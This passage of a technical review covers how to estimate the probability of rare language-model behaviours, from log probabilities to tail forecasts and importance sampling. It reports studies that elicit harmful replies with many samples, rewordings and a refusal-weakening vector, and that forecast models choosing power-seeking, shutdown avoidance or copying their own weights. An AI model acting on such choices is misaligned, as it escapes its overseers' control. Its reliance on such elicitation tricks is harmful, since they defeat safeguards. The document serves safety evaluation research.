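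Recent resampling experiments suggest that a single correct reply can hide how likely the model was to go wrong. *FoE* (2026) studies reasoning models that write several solutions to a problem in a row. The study cut correct solutions at an intermediate point and sampled 100 new continuations from there. Fewer than 1% of the continuations of first solutions ended in a wrong answer, but the average rates for second, third and fourth solutions were about 15%, 22% and 18%.

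*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which the original run had gone wrong through harmful overthinking, meaning that further reasoning turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. New chains made this error only 23.8% of the time on problems where the first chain had made it, and 2.1% of the time on problems where the first chain had stayed correct. The error therefore depends on both the problem and chance. The 23.8% is imprecise because only ten problems fell into that group.

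Researchers should take the answer from the end of the reply, not from the reasoning. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes several cases in which a model drawing a random number settled on one number while reasoning and then gave a different one.

### Agreement within a single list

In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) seem to offer direct evidence that token probabilities predict behaviour. They gave eight models a target distribution, such as 70% for the number 2 and 10% each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a list of several hundred numbers drawn from it. They then compared the target, the frequencies in the finished list, and the model's token probabilities averaged over every step of that list.

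The averaged token probabilities were very close to the list frequencies. Gu and colleagues measure the distance between them by dividing the summed differences by the number of possible values. On the 70% target, the average total variation distance was 0.014 for one group of four models and 0.036 for the other. They take this closeness as a sign that token probabilities effectively determine the results.

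But the two quantities agree largely by construction. Let $p_t$ be the probability of "2" at step $t$ of a list with $n$ numbers, and let $X_t$ be 1 if the software draws "2" there and 0 otherwise. Given the list so far, the expected value of $X_t$ is exactly $p_t$. The gap between frequency and average probability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(X_t - p_t)$$

which has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 2.9 percentage points for 300 numbers. This holds for any model, however badly it follows the target. It also explains why the gap was smaller in the first group, whose models were nearly certain at each step and so left little to chance. The largest gaps came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on a target with nine values, probably because their interface revealed only the five likeliest tokens at each step.

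Four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3, often gave nearly all the probability at a step to one number, and the favoured number changed as the list grew. Gu and colleagues call these D-models, for deterministic. The other four, including Mistral Small and GPT-4o, had token probabilities closer to the target throughout. They call these E-models, for exploratory.

In a D-model, the probability of an answer at any one step poorly predicts how often that answer appears in the whole list. A model that repeated "A, A, B" with complete certainty would answer B a third of the time without ever giving B a probability of 33%. If asked for a single answer in each of many separate calls, it would always answer A.

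Gu and colleagues also found that raising the temperature had less effect on D-models. The odds formula predicts this, because a token with a probability of 99.9% still has 99% at a temperature of 1.5.

### Different probabilities from identical calls

A fairer test takes the probabilities from one call and the answers from others. Thelwall and Yang (2025) did this in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, using GPT-4o mini and 96,800 journal articles. They asked the model five times to rate each article from one to four stars, and recorded the probabilities of the possible scores at the point where it gave the rating. The prompt asked for only the score and limited replies to five tokens, so the test was close to the simplest case.

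The recorded probabilities matched the scores from other calls about the same article closely, but not exactly, partly because the probabilities themselves varied between calls. In one example, four identical requests produced the same reply, "Score: 3*", but two of the calls gave four stars a probability of 18% and the other two gave it 8%, a difference of 0.93 in log-odds, which is far too large to be rounding error. A fifth call, whose reply opened with bold formatting, gave four stars 10%.

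Two researchers who each made one call, moments apart, might report probabilities for the same minority answer that differ by more than a factor of two. The answer's long-run frequency is the average over all such calls, so a single call isn't enough to estimate it. The mean of these five calls is about 12%.

Commercial interfaces also omit part of the distribution. GPT-4o mini's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, and Thelwall and Yang assigned zero probability to any score not among them. An answer outside the top five could still appear in samples.

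### A biased coin can be predictable

A different criticism of token probabilities is that they don't match the probabilities of real-world events. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to carry out ten random tasks, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die. Both models gave "heads" a probability of nearly 1. GPT-4.1 gave a roll of 4 a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt said the die was fair.

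These token probabilities accurately predicted the models' replies, although they are wrong for a real coin or die. Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin-flip calls, and GPT-4.1 answered "4" in all ten die-roll calls.

The DeepSeek model's die rolls were more repetitive than its token probabilities would predict. When the prompt did not mention fairness, the model rolled a 4 in all five calls, although its average probability for the number it gave was only about 0.3. If the software had drawn independently from those probabilities, the chance of five 4s in a row would have been well under 1%. Perhaps the service sampled at a lower temperature than the one behind the reported probabilities, or perhaps the recorded token was not the one that determined the answer. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

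### When log probabilities are enough

Log probabilities can replace sampling if the first token determines the answer and the option tokens have nearly all the probability. The researcher also needs the prompt, temperature and truncation rule that the model will run with. A majority-count score doesn't require the temperature, because temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely.

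Under these conditions, log probabilities are much more precise than samples. To distinguish a model that answers B 30% of the time from one that answers B 31% of the time, a researcher would need more than 30,000 sampled replies from each, assuming 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the models are open, running each one once would be enough. With a commercial interface, the researcher would need several calls to measure how much the reported probabilities vary.

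Guo and colleagues recommend some quick checks before trusting such a score. A researcher can add up the probability on the permitted answers, see which token is most likely overall, and let the model continue freely to see what it writes. The options must also begin with different tokens. In Phi-3, one of the models they used, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first-token probabilities could not distinguish them.

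Researchers need to sample replies when a model chooses its own opening words, reasons before it answers, or can show the behaviour in many wordings, and when the provider doesn't disclose how it samples. A few hundred replies per question are usually enough, unless the behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample of that size. If a test has too many questions for this, researchers can sample replies to a random subset of them and compare the behaviour's frequency with its log probability. A close match supports using log probabilities for the remaining questions, provided the prompt format and sampling settings stay the same.

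## How can the probability of a rare behaviour be estimated?

A few hundred sampled replies give a good estimate of the probability of an answer that a model gives 30% of the time, but almost no information about a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies. Such a behaviour still matters if the model writes millions of replies. To estimate its probability, researchers either extrapolate from the test prompts that come closest to producing it, or make it more common and then correct the estimate for the increase.

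### Why ordinary tests miss rare behaviours

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in one reply in 10,000, independently each time. The chance that 1,000 test replies contain no example is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. A million replies would contain about 100 examples.

A test that finds no examples of a behaviour still sets an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no examples in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Seeing none in 1,000 replies therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million replies. Measuring the rate takes far more replies than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million replies.

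Small chances can also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If instead 1% of tasks cause the agent to misbehave at every step and the rest never do, the average chance per step is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks contain any misbehaviour.

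### A small chance everywhere or a large chance somewhere

Prompts, like tasks, can differ in how often they lead to a behaviour. One model might show the behaviour in one reply in 10,000 whatever the prompt, while another might always show it after one prompt in 10,000 and never otherwise. Both have an average rate of 0.01%, so a test that samples one reply to each of many random prompts cannot distinguish them.

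Sampling each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two models, but only if the test includes prompts that trigger the behaviour in the second. With 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, the first model would produce about 100 cases, spread over about 95 prompts. The second would have a 90% chance of producing none. For the second model, 1,000 replies to each prompt are no more informative than one, because only new prompts can reveal the behaviour. Its rate could also jump after release if users shared a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

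Real models often have small chances on many prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. They counted the requests that led to at least one harmful reply, first with a single greedy reply and then with 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
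|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and with this many replies even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the tested model never did anything harmful. The OLMo result implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 OLMo replies, provided its errors were spread evenly over requests. A similar error rate on the Llama models would explain only a small part of their results.

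### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled reply to a particular prompt shows a particular behaviour. This measure can show that a prompt came close to producing the behaviour even when a sampled reply doesn't show it. On the money question, the elicitation probability of B is 30%. A system prompt that casts the assistant as a payday lender's salesman might raise it, and a developer may want to know how high it could go across 100,000 different system prompts.

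Elicitation probabilities can be computed in three ways. The first is to take the probability of one fixed sentence that shows the behaviour, which needs only a single run of the network. The second is to take the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. This also needs only one run and gives higher values, but it applies only if the user can write the start of the model's reply. The third and most direct way is to sample many replies and count those that show the behaviour.

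From these probabilities they forecast three things about a future set of $n$ prompts: the highest elicitation probability among them, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one case if the model replies once to each prompt. The last of these, which they call aggregate risk, is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. It can be high even when every $p_i$ is low.

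The forecast itself converts each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

$$\ln P(\psi_i>\psi) \approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast shrinks it by another third at each further step:

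| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws tends to follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. The argument for the Gumbel over the other two is based on an analogy with how pretraining loss falls as training grows, so most of the evidence for the straight line has to come from the experiments.

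### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested misuse by having a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested misaligned actions by writing 100,000 system prompts and combining them with two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The prompt ended at an open bracket, so the elicitation probability was the probability of the option letter, as in the money question.

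The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts and were compared with results from much larger sets of prompts from the same source. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Behaviour | Forecast quantity | Line through the tail | Bell curve |
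|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | Highest probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Harmful keyword | Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misaligned option | Highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned option | Share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail line had lower error than the bell curve on every row. Using more test prompts reduced the error further. For the fixed sentence, the error in the highest probability among 10,000 prompts fell from 2.15 with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. Forecasting further ahead increased the error surprisingly little. With 1,000 test prompts, the error in aggregate risk rose from 1.14 at 10,000 prompts to 1.36 at 500,000.

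An average error of 1.67 powers of ten is a factor of nearly 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer using this method cannot tell beforehand whether a given forecast is one of the very poor ones.

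The error of 0.06 for misaligned options is less impressive than it looks, because probabilities on two-option questions can be close to 1, and a forecast of 50% for a true value of 100% has an error of only 0.3. When Jones and colleagues kept only the questions on which no test prompt raised the misaligned option's probability above 50%, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

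Another, smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 replies for each of 10,000 misuse prompts and looked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. The forecast of the highest probability had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would never be exceeded. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four.

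### Importance sampling

Extrapolation never needs to observe the behaviour. Importance sampling takes the opposite approach. The researcher draws from a different distribution, $q$, in which the behaviour is common, and weights each draw by how much less likely it was under the original distribution, $p$:

$$P_p(\text{behaviour}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ shows the behaviour}]\right]$$

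Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under $p$ and 1 in 2 under $q$, and each reply showing the behaviour is 5,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. Each of these replies then has a weight of 0.0002. In 200 draws from $q$, about 100 replies show the behaviour, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0002 / 200, or 0.0001. The standard error is about 7% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling from $p$ would need about two million replies for the same precision.

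Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with others on transformers of one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input, a string of about 20 to 35 tokens drawn independently from a fixed list, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

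Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that tended to increase the target token's logit, treating each position separately. The other used a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that increased the logit only when they appeared together.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs instead of searching for ones that produce the target token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the network's internal state just before the output layer for each of $n$ inputs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, giving $n^2$ artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target token. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

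Both importance-sampling methods outperformed QLD, which outperformed the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method did only slightly better than always guessing the best constant, the baseline used in place of ordinary sampling. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the position-by-position one did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

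Wu and Hilton still think methods like QLD are promising, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if you treat the outputs as random.

Their ranking also depends on a correction that would be unavailable in practice, because it uses a formula fitted to known true probabilities. They applied it to each method's estimates because their scoring rule gives an estimate of zero an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero and needs no correction. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

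Parulekar and Liu added a method called splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100 million can be broken into eight successive steps, each with a 10% chance. Their version worked on the network's internal states, and it usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different methods depending on whether they worry more about missing a catastrophe or about false alarms.

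### Estimating rare replies from larger models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete replies from models such as Llama 3.1 8B, rather than to single tokens from a tiny network. They held the prompt fixed and made harmful replies common by adding a vector to the model's internal state that weakens its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas ordinary sampling with that many replies would have had only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful reply.

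Long replies are difficult to handle because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that modest differences at each token can produce extremely uneven weights. If the original model gave each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the altered model did, the reply would have a weight of about 17,000 and could dominate the estimate. In some configurations, Angell and colleagues limit the problem by letting the altered model write only the opening tokens. The original model writes the rest, so the ratios for those tokens are all 1.

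They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. A behaviour with a probability of 0.01% would appear once on average in that many samples, so the check is informative for probabilities well above that. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm.

Other recent methods avoid building an altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly edit a reply and accept or reject each edit, which moves the sample towards unusual replies at a known rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but use its internal states to identify unfinished replies that look likely to end in the rare event and keep moving their budget to those replies.

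All of these methods need more access than commercial providers normally give. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies, and tests it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The method applies splitting to the prompts, moving in stages towards those that produce longer replies. It can estimate the probability of an extremely long reply from as few as 200 queries.

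### Do the test prompts resemble those in use?

The probabilities from this last method apply to artificial prompts, which a program assembles from another model's vocabulary. Changing that model changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in real use.

Ordinary rewording also has large effects. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be very wrong for other wordings of the same request.

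Using many wordings of a request helps estimate the probability of a rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of rewordings to reliably forecast the worst of the other 70%. But this was an easy test, since the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

Jones and colleagues also drew test prompts and later prompts from the same source, and they acknowledge that real users may change their behaviour. Even when the source is the same, a small test can miss some kinds of prompt. Suppose the worked forecast above also included a kind of prompt that makes up one in 20,000 and elicits the behaviour 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%. About five such prompts would appear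 among the 100,000, so the true maximum would be 90%.

### Does the tail keep its shape?

A gradual bend in the tail can also make the forecast wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the line overestimates the risk if scores beyond the test set rise more slowly than the line, and underestimates it if they rise faster. Even when the true tail is straight, the usual way of fitting the line tends to overestimate the risk. That fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts of the highest probability for a fixed harmful sentence were too low only 34% of the time.

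Forecasts for real prompts had the opposite error. Schwarzer and Niekum scored toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The study covers only one data set and one kind of behaviour, but an error in the same direction across eleven models is unlikely to be noise.

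They propose fixing this by training the model until its tail follows the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because a model may learn to fail in ways that the score does not capture.

### Can one output stand for a whole behaviour?

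The elicitation probabilities that take the least compute to calculate describe one fixed sentence or word, while the behaviour includes every reply with the same meaning. The fixed sentence's share of the behaviour varies between prompts, so researchers cannot correct for the difference by multiplying by a constant. For example, a request for a numbered list could make harmful instructions more likely and the fixed sentence less likely, so the riskiest prompt might receive one of the lowest scores. Jones and colleagues partly checked this in their repeated-sampling experiment, where the highest probabilities still often followed a roughly straight line. That result supports using the same forecasting method for broader behaviours, but it does not show that the fixed sentence and the broader behaviour are most likely on the same prompts.

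In the password game, a score based only on the first token can miss replies that reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before they trained it, and 388 revealed the password. In 170 of those, the password appeared only after the first token.
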